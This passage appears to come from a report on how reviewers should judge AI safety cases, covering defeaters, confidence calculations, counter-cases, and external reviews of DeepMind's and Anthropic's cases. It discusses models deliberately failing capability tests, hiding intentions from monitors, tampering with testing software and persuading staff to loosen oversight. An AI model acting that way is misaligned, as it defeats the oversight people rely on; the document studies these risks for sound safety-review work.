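While using eliminative argumentation, BlackBerry QNX found the problems that its earlier safety cases had missed. According to Hobbs, the company prepared safety cases for its operating system in 2010 and every year from 2012 to 2016. It wrote each one twice, as a Goal Structuring Notation diagram for outside auditors and as a network of probabilities for its own engineers. For the 2018 certification, it asked engineers how a claim could fail instead of whether it held.

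One claim was about a list of bugs that could affect safety, which QNX is supposed to send customers regularly. If people had been asked whether the company did so, they would have said yes. Instead, the engineers deliberately doubted the list and asked whether it might be incomplete, inaccurate or late. They could not rule out that it was late, and when they investigated, they found that the company had not always kept to the schedule. QNX now tracks this in a quarterly management review.

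The engineers raised many doubts and eliminated most of them, which left more than twenty real problems. QNX fixed some immediately, but others would take longer, so it sent thirteen concession requests to its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, a company admits that it does not yet fully comply with part of a standard and explains how it will. The certifier therefore learned about shortcomings that it could not have found in the earlier safety cases.

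This is a company's own before-and-after account, without a control group. The engineers may have searched harder because the method was new, and they had several more years of experience with the product. The results are still encouraging evidence that the method helps authors, but they don't show how confident the certifier was or whether that confidence became more accurate.

### Assurance 2.0 and the doubts that remain

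Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, developed a method called Assurance 2.0. It combines a conventional argument for safety with a record of objections to that argument. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires a safety case's author to be confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

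Someone with a vague suspicion attaches it to the relevant part of the diagram. The author investigates and may show that it is a false alarm. If the suspicion is justified, the author has to change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept the remaining risk. Until then, the software treats the affected claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, up to the top of the diagram, so a single open doubt keeps the safety case unfinished.

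*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with a new electric light. The safety case's author argues that the light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are fine, and adds a separate claim that nothing else needs checking. Someone objects that a part could work today and fail soon, so the author extends the argument to cover future failures.

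In the small AI safety case, the matching claim would be that only two routes to catastrophe are realistic. If the diagram showed this claim separately, a reviewer who thought of a third route could attach the objection there. Seeing the claim might also prompt a reviewer to look for a third route. But somebody still has to think of one, and Bloomfield and colleagues leave methods of searching for defeaters to separate work.

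Some doubts can't be removed. For example, a system built to survive two faults may encounter three. Bloomfield and Rushby call these residual doubts and ask the safety case's author to estimate the risk from each, meaning its likelihood multiplied by the harm it could do. If the risk from one doubt is above the threshold for concern, the author has to eliminate or reduce it. Smaller doubts may stay, but the author must keep track of their total risk. If an automatic check of a program raises thousands of alarms and people dismiss nearly all of them as false, there can be a significant chance that at least one dismissal was wrong, even if the chance for each is tiny.

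They also derive an upper limit on the probability that the top-level claim is false:

P(claim is false) ≤ P(gap in the reasoning) + P(faulty evidence) + P(faulty step)

Each term on the right is the total probability of the residual doubts of one type. The formula is cautious in assuming that any justified doubt makes the claim false, but it leaves out doubts that nobody has identified.

By this standard, DeepMind's safety case was incomplete. DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own argument and called them important, but still expected the argument to hold in the near future. Outside reviewers pointed out that DeepMind neither estimated the risks from these defeaters nor explained why those risks were acceptable. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so it isn't surprising that they applied his standard, but a reader who had never heard of Assurance 2.0 could also reasonably have asked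 for that estimate and explanation.

### Which doubts to investigate first

A developer may have dozens of defeaters and not enough staff to investigate them all at once. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) ranks them by four factors: how much a defeater could reduce the probability that the top-level claim is true, how much it could damage the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be justified, and how much work it would take to resolve.

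The following example uses three of these factors and leaves out the logic of the argument. The numbers are invented, and multiplying and dividing them is only one simple way to combine the factors.

| Defeater | Chance it is justified | Loss of confidence if it is | Expected loss | Weeks to resolve | Expected loss per week of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The testers gave the model poor supporting software | 30% | 20 points | 6 points | 3 | 2.0 points |
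| The red team missed a method of attack | 20% | 60 points | 12 points | 24 | 0.5 points |
| The model hid its ability | 5% | 80 points | 4 points | 10 | 0.4 points |

A developer who wants to make progress quickly should start with the supporting software, because that doubt takes the least work to settle for the confidence at stake. For a reviewer, the most worrying doubt is the missed method of attack. A developer who follows this order and reaches the release date after a month will have resolved one defeater and left the most serious one open. Barrett and colleagues designed the ranking to help developers use their time well, but a reviewer should find out which defeaters the developer postponed, because they will tend to include the difficult ones.

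### Calculating confidence

Once an author has estimated how doubtful each part of an argument is, it is tempting to combine the estimates into one number. Barrett and colleagues tried this with a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the fragment's overall claim, they needed to be 99.3% confident in every part. If the parts are independent and all of them have to hold, the calculation is

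0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

Adding up the doubts gives nearly the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to 4.9%.

A reviewer of the small AI safety case would need even more confidence. The earlier arithmetic required the chance of a serious flaw to stay under 2%, which would leave less than 0.3% for each of seven parts. Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be very hard to achieve, especially in judgments about the future. They note that several different arguments for the same claim might make the target easier to reach.

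They also suggest asking language models for the estimates. The models play a panel of experts in a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for collecting expert judgments. Another evaluator can repeat the exercise, which is harder with human experts. But similar models may make the same mistake.

The formulas for combining estimates can also produce implausible results. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods and found such results from nine. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an example unsuitable for the purpose. In most cases they tested the methods by making small changes to the inventors' own examples, so it would be hard to argue that they had misused them.

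In one method, reviewers rate how sufficient and how insufficient each piece of evidence is. Its inventors hoped that considering both would reduce confirmation bias. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and good evidence about all of them, and the top-level claim scored 0.801 for sufficiency. They then made the evidence about one hazard nearly worthless. The score fell only to 0.765, which was still acceptable under the method. Next they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it, and the score dropped to 0.079.

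With another method, they varied the reviewer's confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Lowering it from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced the calculated confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%, even though a reviewer at 0.1% is almost certain that the list missed something.

These examples do not prove that every such calculation is useless, but Graydon and Holloway found no strong evidence that any of the twelve methods was accurate enough to use in deciding whether a critical system should go into service. Precise numbers may also make a guess look like a measurement. Hobbs jokes about estimates of "about 60%" and "about 75%" producing a confidence of 78.73662772635%.

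Newer methods try to handle objections more carefully. *Certus* (2025) presents a language for writing confidence calculations in which a defeater lowers confidence in the claim it challenges. Before calculating, the software checks the author's formulas against twelve rules for defeaters, which should catch some badly written formulas but not bad estimates. In Assurance 2.0, authors calculate probabilities only for an argument that is already logically sound. This is sensible because a serious objection then stops the process before many good test results can outweigh it.

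### How answered objections affect the reader

Bloomfield and Rushby keep a record of answered defeaters partly to help reviewers, who may find that "their own doubts have been anticipated and answered". This could save a reviewer a good deal of work, but answering objections in advance is also a well-known way to persuade people.

Two meta-analyses of communication experiments, by Mike Allen in 1991 and Daniel O'Keefe in 1999, compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones. Both found that messages that raised and refuted opposing arguments were, on average, more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive. In advertisements, however, O'Keefe found that leaving opposing arguments unanswered made little difference to persuasion. He also found that messages were more credible when they refuted opposing arguments.

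The average differences were small, and the audiences were mostly not professional reviewers. The experiments measured whether people moved toward the message's conclusion, not whether they became more accurate. An expert who can tell a good answer from a bad one may respond differently. Even so, the results suggest that an author who wants approval should include objections that are easy to answer and leave out the others.

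Whoever writes the safety case can omit serious defeaters, classify them as minor, or fill the document with trivial ones. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking" and admit that their standard form does not prevent it. The experiments on weak opponents suggest that a reviewer who sees only weak objections may become more confident than one who sees none.

An honest list of open defeaters has the opposite problem, because it makes the author's case look weaker. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an AI safety case with a table of its own defeaters. One of them, rated "high" and listed as acknowledged but unresolved, is that an AI system could act faster than its overseers can respond, however stealthy it is. An accompanying note warns readers not to treat open defeaters as evidence that the case will fail. The warning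 is partly fair, since an uninvestigated doubt may be a false alarm. But the doubt may also be correct, and under Assurance 2.0 the claims it affects would count as unsupported until someone resolved it.

### Finding flaws and judging what is left

Recording defeaters could make systems safer but reviewers more overconfident. Suppose 10 of 100 safety cases have a serious flaw, and reviewers put the chance of a flaw at 5% in each. Their estimate is too low, but it is above the 2% limit for approval, so they reject all 100. The people writing the cases then start recording defeaters, and in doing so find and repair four of the flaws. The answered objections impress the reviewers, who lower their estimate to 1% and approve every case, including the six that are still flawed.

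Writing objections into the cases has cut the number of flawed ones from ten to six. But the true chance of a flaw is 6%, not the 1% that reviewers estimate, so their error has grown from a factor of two to a factor of six. If a flaw leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe, as in the earlier arithmetic, the average risk is 0.3%, three times the limit.

If the authors had found nine of the ten flaws, an estimate of 1% would have been exactly right. So a reviewer who reads a list of answered objections needs to know how thoroughly the authors searched for flaws. The number of objections is a poor guide to this. The software for Assurance 2.0 can report how many defeaters the developers proposed and examined, as a sign of their diligence, but a company could easily increase this number if it knew reviewers were looking at it.

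The more useful information on Gohar and colleagues' form would show reviewers whether an objection came from an accident, a test or a meeting, what expertise the people who raised it had, and why the company dismissed it. Reviewers could then pick a few dismissed objections and check the company's reasons themselves. Gohar and colleagues have tried the form on two systems but leave studies of its users to future work, so it isn't known whether the extra information improves reviewers' judgment or only makes the document look more thorough.

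How the author displays the objections may also matter. The Assurance 2.0 software hides resolved defeaters by default, which keeps the diagram readable, but a reviewer who doesn't reveal them sees something much like an ordinary one-sided safety case. Barrett and colleagues recommend using pictures rather than text to show executives the level of confidence. Kelly's warning about large, colorful diagrams is a good reason to make unresolved defeaters at least as prominent as the claims they challenge.

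DeepMind's list of defeaters seems to have helped the outside reviewers of its safety case, who built on several of them to argue that the case relied too heavily on human oversight. But these reviewers had set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and their team included specialists in safety engineering. When each member first read the case alone, those with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more of its problems. Reviewers who had less experience, or who were not trying to show that the system was unsafe, might have made less use of the list.

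## Commissioning a separate case against safety

A developer that records objections to its own safety case also decides which ones to include and whether it has answered them. Someone else could write a separate counter-case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is unsafe or has not been shown to be safe. In 2026 outside researchers tried this on a safety case from Google DeepMind. They found serious gaps but did not test whether reading about them would help a decision-maker judge the model more accurately.

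### Two meanings of "risk case"

After the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep its safety cases but call them risk cases. Each type of aircraft would have one short document, backed by a single register of its risks. The military would write the document instead of paying the manufacturer to, and the people who fly and repair the aircraft would have a major role. He did not propose a second author or an opposing argument.

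Even Haddon-Cave's suggested definition of a risk case, "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed" to a level as low as reasonably practicable, leans toward a favorable answer. An author who has to confirm that risks are under control could still neglect signs that they aren't. Haddon-Cave also endorsed somewhat stronger advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at York, who wanted the author to point out where the controls fall short and what needs fixing.

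The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group proposes, by analogy with the courts, that a safety case can contain just the argument that a system is safe, as long as there is also an "unsafe case" for the opposite conclusion. The two cases can be separate documents or a single document that puts proportionate effort into each. The group insists that the duty holder, the person or organization legally accountable for safety, consider both before deciding. It doesn't specify who would write the unsafe case.

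Clymer and colleagues propose a "risk case", a second document that a competent group of third-party experts would write and a regulator would read alongside the developer's safety case. They credit Haddon-Cave and Leveson with the concern behind this proposal. They want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case, and suggest that regulators pay for it. The two sides would then respond to each other several times, partly in person, before the regulator decided.

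Clymer and colleagues model these exchanges on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When the agency is unsure about a new drug, it can call a public meeting where the manufacturer presents its evidence, the agency's scientists present their own analysis, and a panel of outside experts discusses both and votes. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote. They would copy four features of this process: outside experts, participation by the public and other organizations, a public record of everything that isn't commercially sensitive, and a formal vote.

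The panel in an FDA meeting judges the drug rather than arguing against it. The agency's scientists come closest to being the manufacturer's opponents, and they can play that role well because the manufacturer has to give them its data. If an AI regulator set up a similar panel without getting developers' data, it would have nobody able to write a good risk case for the panel to judge.

Haddon-Cave also disagrees with Clymer and colleagues about who knows enough to describe the risks. He had seen consultants write about aircraft they had never examined, so he wanted the work done in-house. Clymer and colleagues worry more about authors who would gain from approval. Both concerns seem justified. At BlackBerry QNX, the company's own programmers knew about the skipped code checks, and no outsider could have learned of them from the safety case. An independent team would probably need to interview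 people like these programmers, with some assurance that their employer would not punish them for talking.

### DeepMind's either-or argument

As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* summarizes it, DeepMind's argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
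2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that stealth, or it lacks that awareness.

If *H* means that the model can cause severe harm, *S* that it has the stealth and *A* that it has the awareness, the argument is

*H* → (*S* and *A*)

(not *S*) or (not *A*)

Therefore, not *H*.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. It is also convenient for a developer, who only needs evidence that the model lacks one of the two abilities. If there is a 10% chance that the model secretly has the stealth and an independent 10% chance that it secretly has the awareness, the chance that it has both is only 1%.

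The outside reviewers thought that one ability might be enough. A stealthy model with no awareness of its situation could find the information it needs in its instructions. A model with awareness but little stealth could persuade employees to loosen their oversight, or act openly if the people around it approved. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities. With the same 10% chances, the probability that it has at least one is

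1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

Changing "or" to "and" would raise the chance of a false premise from 1% to 19%, without any change in the test results. The chance of a false premise is not the chance of severe harm, because having one of the abilities would not guarantee a catastrophe. The 1% is also too low if the two chances are connected. For example, a model that deliberately did badly on one set of tests would probably do badly on the other.

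The reviewers also noticed that DeepMind's top-level claim was broader than its argument. The text is about severe harm through scheming, but the claim in the diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That makes the premise about oversight even more important.

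### The three counter-cases

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the project for three months, or roughly four person-months. They brainstormed counter-cases and developed the three most promising. In all three, they argued only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

**Evaluations.** The first counter-case attacks the premise that the model lacks one of the two abilities. It combines six arguments, any of which would be enough if strong. One is that DeepMind's reasoning is circular. A model that understood its situation could deliberately fail a test of that understanding, and would have a motive to. A reviewer who treats the failed tests as evidence that the model lacks this ability must therefore already assume that it does.

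Another argument is that the tests supply less evidence than their number suggests. DeepMind ran eleven tests of awareness, but nine of them checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Of the five tests of stealth, they thought two meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two weakly opposed it. A reader who sees sixteen results may therefore feel surer than the evidence warrants.

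For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate evidence that the model lacked the abilities in the tests, but only weak evidence that it would lack them in actual use.

The second counter-case disputes the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to evade human oversight. DeepMind based this premise on a comparison with human employees. The reviewers point out that the comparison assumes that ordinary oversight has worked on people, that companies will watch AI systems at least as closely, and that AI systems are similar enough to people for the comparison to hold.

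Their counterexamples target the first assumption. Besides the faulty CrowdStrike update, they cite Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On August 1, 2012, the firm deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to an important system and the ordinary controls failed, without anyone needing to act covertly.

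The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but Knight Capital's loss was below the threshold. Both events were also accidents. They disprove the literal claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage. Even so, an employee who shipped the same faulty update on purpose might well have passed the same checks. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, a French bank that lost billions in 2008 to a trader who acted deliberately. He also hid what he was doing, so his case is weaker evidence on whether stealth is necessary.

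The other two assumptions look even weaker. AI systems can act faster than people and produce more work than anyone can check, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. If AI systems also help write the software that monitors later models, oversight will depend partly on the systems being monitored.

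The third counter-case is that the conclusion may not stay true even if both premises are. DeepMind's evidence covers one version of a model at one time, and not the company's processes or organization. The company could update the model without repeating the tests. The testing software could be faulty, or the model could tamper with it. Commercial pressure could lead managers to weaken the oversight, and the staff might lack the skills or habits to notice problems. Because of risks like these, companies in aviation, nuclear power and medicine have to show that their processes and organization are sound as well as their product. It is reasonable to demand the same of DeepMind, but a critic could demand it of almost any AI safety case that relies on test results, so a regulator would learn less about Gemini 2.5 Pro from this counter-case than from the other two.

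DeepMind had already raised ten of the twenty objections in the reviewers' published list. The reviewers added substantial ones of their own, including the flaw in the either-or step, the narrowness of the awareness tests and the accidents at other companies. A regulator who read only DeepMind's list would have had to find these alone.

However, the comparison is a little unfair to DeepMind. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had written it as exploratory research. Several of their complaints, such as the lack of a hazard log or a target for acceptable risk, matter much less for a research paper. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

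Otherwise, the team worked from published documents. They could question DeepMind's evidence but could not test the model to produce their own. They also spent much of their time reconstructing information a developer would normally have at hand, such as a description of the system and the ways it could cause harm. They write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case and asked for the missing material before going further.

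A shorter review might have found many of the same problems. When the six members first read the safety case on their own, their notes together already contained many of the later criticisms. The notes also included a few doubts that were missing from the detailed analysis, such as that DeepMind had asked only whether the model was able to scheme, not whether it was inclined to. Two members also spent time formally weighing the evidence, which they found useful as an exercise, though the outputs were not directly useful.

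### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The team that reviewed DeepMind's argument was openly adversarial and had little access. Anthropic's risk reports make a case much like a safety case. Anthropic, by contrast, has shown METR confidential material, and METR has tried to judge the company's argument rather than oppose it.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automation of research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models |
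| What METR saw or heard | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to a checklist, one employee interview | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Confidential supplement, including an internal review and the questions in a staff survey |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Checked the review for confidential information and changed nothing | Could veto the review; METR reworded one minor point | Could veto the review; no redactions |
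| Main disagreement | Whether the model could hide bad intentions without writing them down | Whether the model behaved better because it recognized tests, and how capable it was | Whether a survey of 16 employees was adequate evidence |
| Did METR accept the conclusion? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only with evidence from outside the report |

METR had access that let it find things no reader of the public reports could have found. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised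 parts of its report.

The survey in the May 2026 review shows how an author can lean toward concluding that a system is safe without deliberately leaving anything out. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five did not at first choose the most reassuring answer. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic went back to these five to clarify their answers, but not to the employees who had given reassuring ones. This kind of follow-up can correct answers that are mistakenly worrying but not answers that are mistakenly reassuring.

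One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. The most reassuring answer people could choose was only "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even sixteen such answers could not have established that the risk was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) writes that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion from the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research.

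METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) similarly cautions that METR would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding whether to permit a release would not have that evidence. It is also weak evidence about a rare catastrophe.

Anthropic revised its reports in response to METR's criticism, which improved the reports but can make the final reviews look milder than the review process was. In 2025, METR's list shrank from 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 significant and 9 minor. Revisions removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues from the March 2026 review. For both 2026 reviews, METR published assessments of the original and updated reports. It recommended reading the earlier assessment because it describes the report as Anthropic first submitted it (METR,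 2026).

The veto is the clearest limit on METR's independence. Anthropic evidently did not use it to suppress these reviews, whose criticisms are blunt in places, but a reviewer who knows that a company can block publication may write more cautiously. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the reports, so people might have noticed if a review never appeared. In the future, METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions.

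External review also remains at the company's discretion. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

METR has gone beyond reviewing what companies write. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. A third party wrote the assessment, as Clymer and colleagues want, but METR was trying to estimate the risk rather than argue one side, so a regulator that wants someone to argue against safety would have to ask for that.

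### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Someone assigned to argue against a safety case may have less effect than someone who actually doubts it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends that people in meetings play devil's advocate, and that authors ask colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?" The evidence on assigned critics is mixed.

In 1990 Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of laboratory studies in which people made decisions with the help of an expert's recommendation. Those who also received a devil's advocate's critique generally did better than those given only the recommendation. The results were less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which a second adviser presents a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The finding on devil's advocates is mildly encouraging for counter-cases like the three about DeepMind, which criticize an argument without trying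 to prove its opposite.

In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. The sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking in others. Devil's advocates could prompt people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. A review committee that appoints the same person to object at every meeting might get a similar result, and its members could still feel that they had considered the other side.

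An assigned critic may soon come to believe the case against safety, since the law students in Spamann's experiment quickly came to favor the side they were given. But a regulator who commissioned the counter-case would know that its author was hired to object, and might discount it for that reason. The regulator could look instead for critics who had doubts before they were hired, such as an employee who opposed the release. These experiments used students and small groups, though, and a written counter-case with good evidence may persuade a regulator whatever its author believes.

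### Objections to counter-cases

A person whose job is to find fault will usually find some, so the SCSC group's worry about bias toward danger applies here too. Clymer's proposal partly avoids this bias because the regulator also reads the developer's document, but the experiment by Lind and colleagues showed that two opposing biases don't always cancel.

A critic also has an advantage when arguing only that a developer has not proved its case. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument compared it with industries that must show failure probabilities of about one in a billion. No known method can show this by testing a system from the outside. By that standard, no AI developer could rely on such tests, and the counter-case would always succeed. The regulator needs to know whether the developer has met the threshold that applies, so the critic should have to argue about that threshold.

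**False balance.** A regulator who reads two documents of equal length may think the question is evenly balanced when nearly every expert agrees. A formal vote like the FDA's would help, since the regulator could see from an eleven-to-one split how strongly the panel leans. The SCSC group's phrase "proportionate effort" could also justify a short counter-case for a low-risk system. For a dangerous system, equal effort is useful even if the critic finds nothing important after a hard search, because that result gives the regulator a good reason for confidence.

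METR's three reviews each took between four and ten weeks from their official start to publication, and the DeepMind review took three months of part-time work. Developers under commercial pressure will want a quicker review. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how often safety cases have serious flaws and how good the critic is. Under the earlier assumptions, approving a flawed case does 50 times as much expected harm as withholding the model for a year.

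If one safety case in ten has a serious flaw that reviewers would otherwise miss, and the critic exposes half of these flaws, the average saving per case is

0.1 × 0.5 × (50 − 1) = 2.45

times the loss from withholding the model for a year. A month's delay costs about a twelfth of that loss, or 0.08, so the counter-case is easily worth the wait. If only one case in a hundred is flawed and the critic finds one flaw in ten, the saving falls to about 0.05, and the delay costs more than it prevents. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would make a poor critic look even worse. It also assumes that work on the counter-case starts only when the model is ready. A critic who began with a draft, as METR did, could cause less delay.

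The best evidence about a model may reveal how its developer trained it or how to get around its safeguards. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument accept that some of this evidence has to stay secret. They want developers to say that it exists, explain what it contributes to the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. METR has done something similar for the public by reading Anthropic's unredacted reports and commenting on whether the redactions were justified. The public still has to trust METR, but that is better than trusting only the company that made the redactions.

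A critic has a reason to be gentle if they depend on the developer for money or access, and to exaggerate if they earn a bonus for every flaw. Public funding, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, would remove the reason to be gentle, and a fee that doesn't depend on the findings would remove the reason to exaggerate. Illinois will require such a fee for its auditors. Four person-months of work is cheap for a large developer or a government. Finding the people may be harder, since a team needs to understand AI, testing and safety engineering.

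**Discouraging publication.** DeepMind received detailed criticism because it published a detailed argument, which the reviewers praised as unusually explicit about its weaknesses. A vague summary would have given them much less to criticize. The reviewers recognize that criticism like theirs could discourage companies from sharing safety cases, so they tried to keep it constructive. They also recommend that a safety case supporting a deployment decision list the company as its author, not individual employees. This might spare researchers some embarrassment, but it would not change the company's incentive. As long as publication is voluntary, the developers that disclose the most will face the strongest counter-cases, so a regulator that commissions counter-cases may need the power to demand the full safety case.

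## A review format built from this evidence, and how to test it

A regulator that has both a safety case and a counter-case still has to decide how its reviewers should read them. The evidence from students, doctors, lawyers and AI advocates suggests a five-step procedure. Each step has some support, but nobody seems to have tested the steps together, or on people who review AI systems.

1. The reviewer reads a plain description of the system and its intended use. Before seeing the developer's conclusion, they write down an estimate of the risk and the ways they would expect the system to cause harm.
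2. They read the case for safety and the case against it at equal depth.
3. They rate how strong the missing arguments probably are.
4. They give a probability that the system is unsafe as well as a probability that it is safe.
5. Each reviewer does all of this alone, and the panel meets only afterward.

### Support for the first four steps

A reviewer who has written down some routes to harm is less dependent on the developer's list. The pruned fault tree study is good evidence that people neglect what a list omits, but it did not test this remedy. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which the outside reviewers wrote from experience, advises reviewers to work out their own routes to harm and compare them with the developer's. It also suggests that they estimate the remaining risk before reading the developer's estimate.

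But an early estimate can be hard to give up. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had people answer 13 questions about natural resources privately, discuss them, and answer again. On average, they changed only three of their 13 best estimates. A reviewer who starts with a bad number may stay too close to it, so it is safer to write down a range and treat the list of routes as more useful than the estimate.

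Of the five steps, reading both sides has the best evidence. The jury experiments and most of the AI debate experiments support it, though few of the judges were experts and the advantage shrank when a lone advocate was usually right.

The evidence for *equal* depth is weaker, and comes mainly from the finding that doctors gave too little weight to possibilities nobody had named. Equal depth is also hard to arrange. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that a large safety case can run to hundreds of pages, in which the reviewer has to find the argument, while a critic may have written only twenty. Reviewers could instead spend equal time on each side. Half of the panel could start with the counter-case, since the courtroom experiments disagree about whether it is better to be heard first or second.

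The third step is based on one experiment with students, in which Brenner and colleagues cut the bias by more than half by asking a single question about the unseen side. The question is still worth asking when a counter-case exists, because the critics might have found more with more time, and the developer might have a good answer to what they did find.

The part of this format with the weakest support is asking reviewers for both the probability that the system is safe and the probability that it is unsafe. If the two add up to 100%, as support theory predicts, the second adds no information, except perhaps when the evidence is strong on both sides. The question would be more useful if reviewers gave a separate probability for each route to harm, with another line for unlisted routes.

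### Judging alone before discussion

A panel can follow whoever speaks first. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes three older studies that found this effect. In one, the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than the members' private opinions did. In two of the three, however, the first speakers had volunteered, so they may have been influential because they were more assertive than the others.

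Stelmakh and colleagues removed that problem at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference. They studied 1,544 papers whose reviewers had disagreed in their written reviews. They asked the most favorable reviewer to open the discussion for about half of the papers, and the least favorable reviewer for the rest. The conference accepted 21% of the first group and 25% of the second. This difference could easily be chance, and it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if panels followed the first speaker.

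This fits the theory that people are hard to sway once they have committed themselves in writing. But every reviewer in the experiment wrote first, so the result does not show what would have happened if they had talked first.

Agreement after a meeting is weak evidence that the panel is right. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between them.

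Discussion can still help people who have judged alone first. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people, mostly psychologists, how likely each of 25 published findings was to hold up when other researchers repeated the study. The participants gave private estimates, talked in groups of five for about 15 minutes per finding, and then gave new private estimates. Of the 625 estimates, 254 became more accurate, 121 less accurate, and 250 stayed the same. Twenty of the 25 people did better overall the second time.

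Hemming and colleagues also found little sign of groupthink, and accuracy improved on two thirds of the questions where people changed their best estimate. The evidence for the whole sequence is fairly good, but the evidence that private judgment has to come first is weaker, because neither study included groups that talked before anyone had judged alone.

*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* (Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues, 2022) proposes that scientific journals work this way, with anonymous estimates and no pressure to reach consensus. It acknowledges that nobody has measured the effect on peer review. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case give the same advice after one project with six people. They think individual assessment followed by discussion produces more varied ideas, and they want reviewers to guard against one another's influence as well as the developer's.

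A safety panel could report the median and spread of the second set of private estimates. A decision-maker should know if one of five reviewers still thinks the system is dangerous.

### An invented review

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model for a year, and the model is weaker than the leading ones. The developer claims the model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, meaning attacks that do more than $1 billion in damage. In the developer's tests, the model attempted forty attacks and failed at all of them. A team of critics had access to the model for a month. The panel will approve the release if the chance that the claim is wrong is below 2%, the limit from the earlier arithmetic. The table shows one reviewer's notes.

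| Step | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Before reading the conclusion | Chance that the claim is wrong: 6%, range 2% to 15%. A customer might connect the model to better software than the developer used. A skilled attacker might use it for the one step they find hardest. It might have failed the tests on purpose. |
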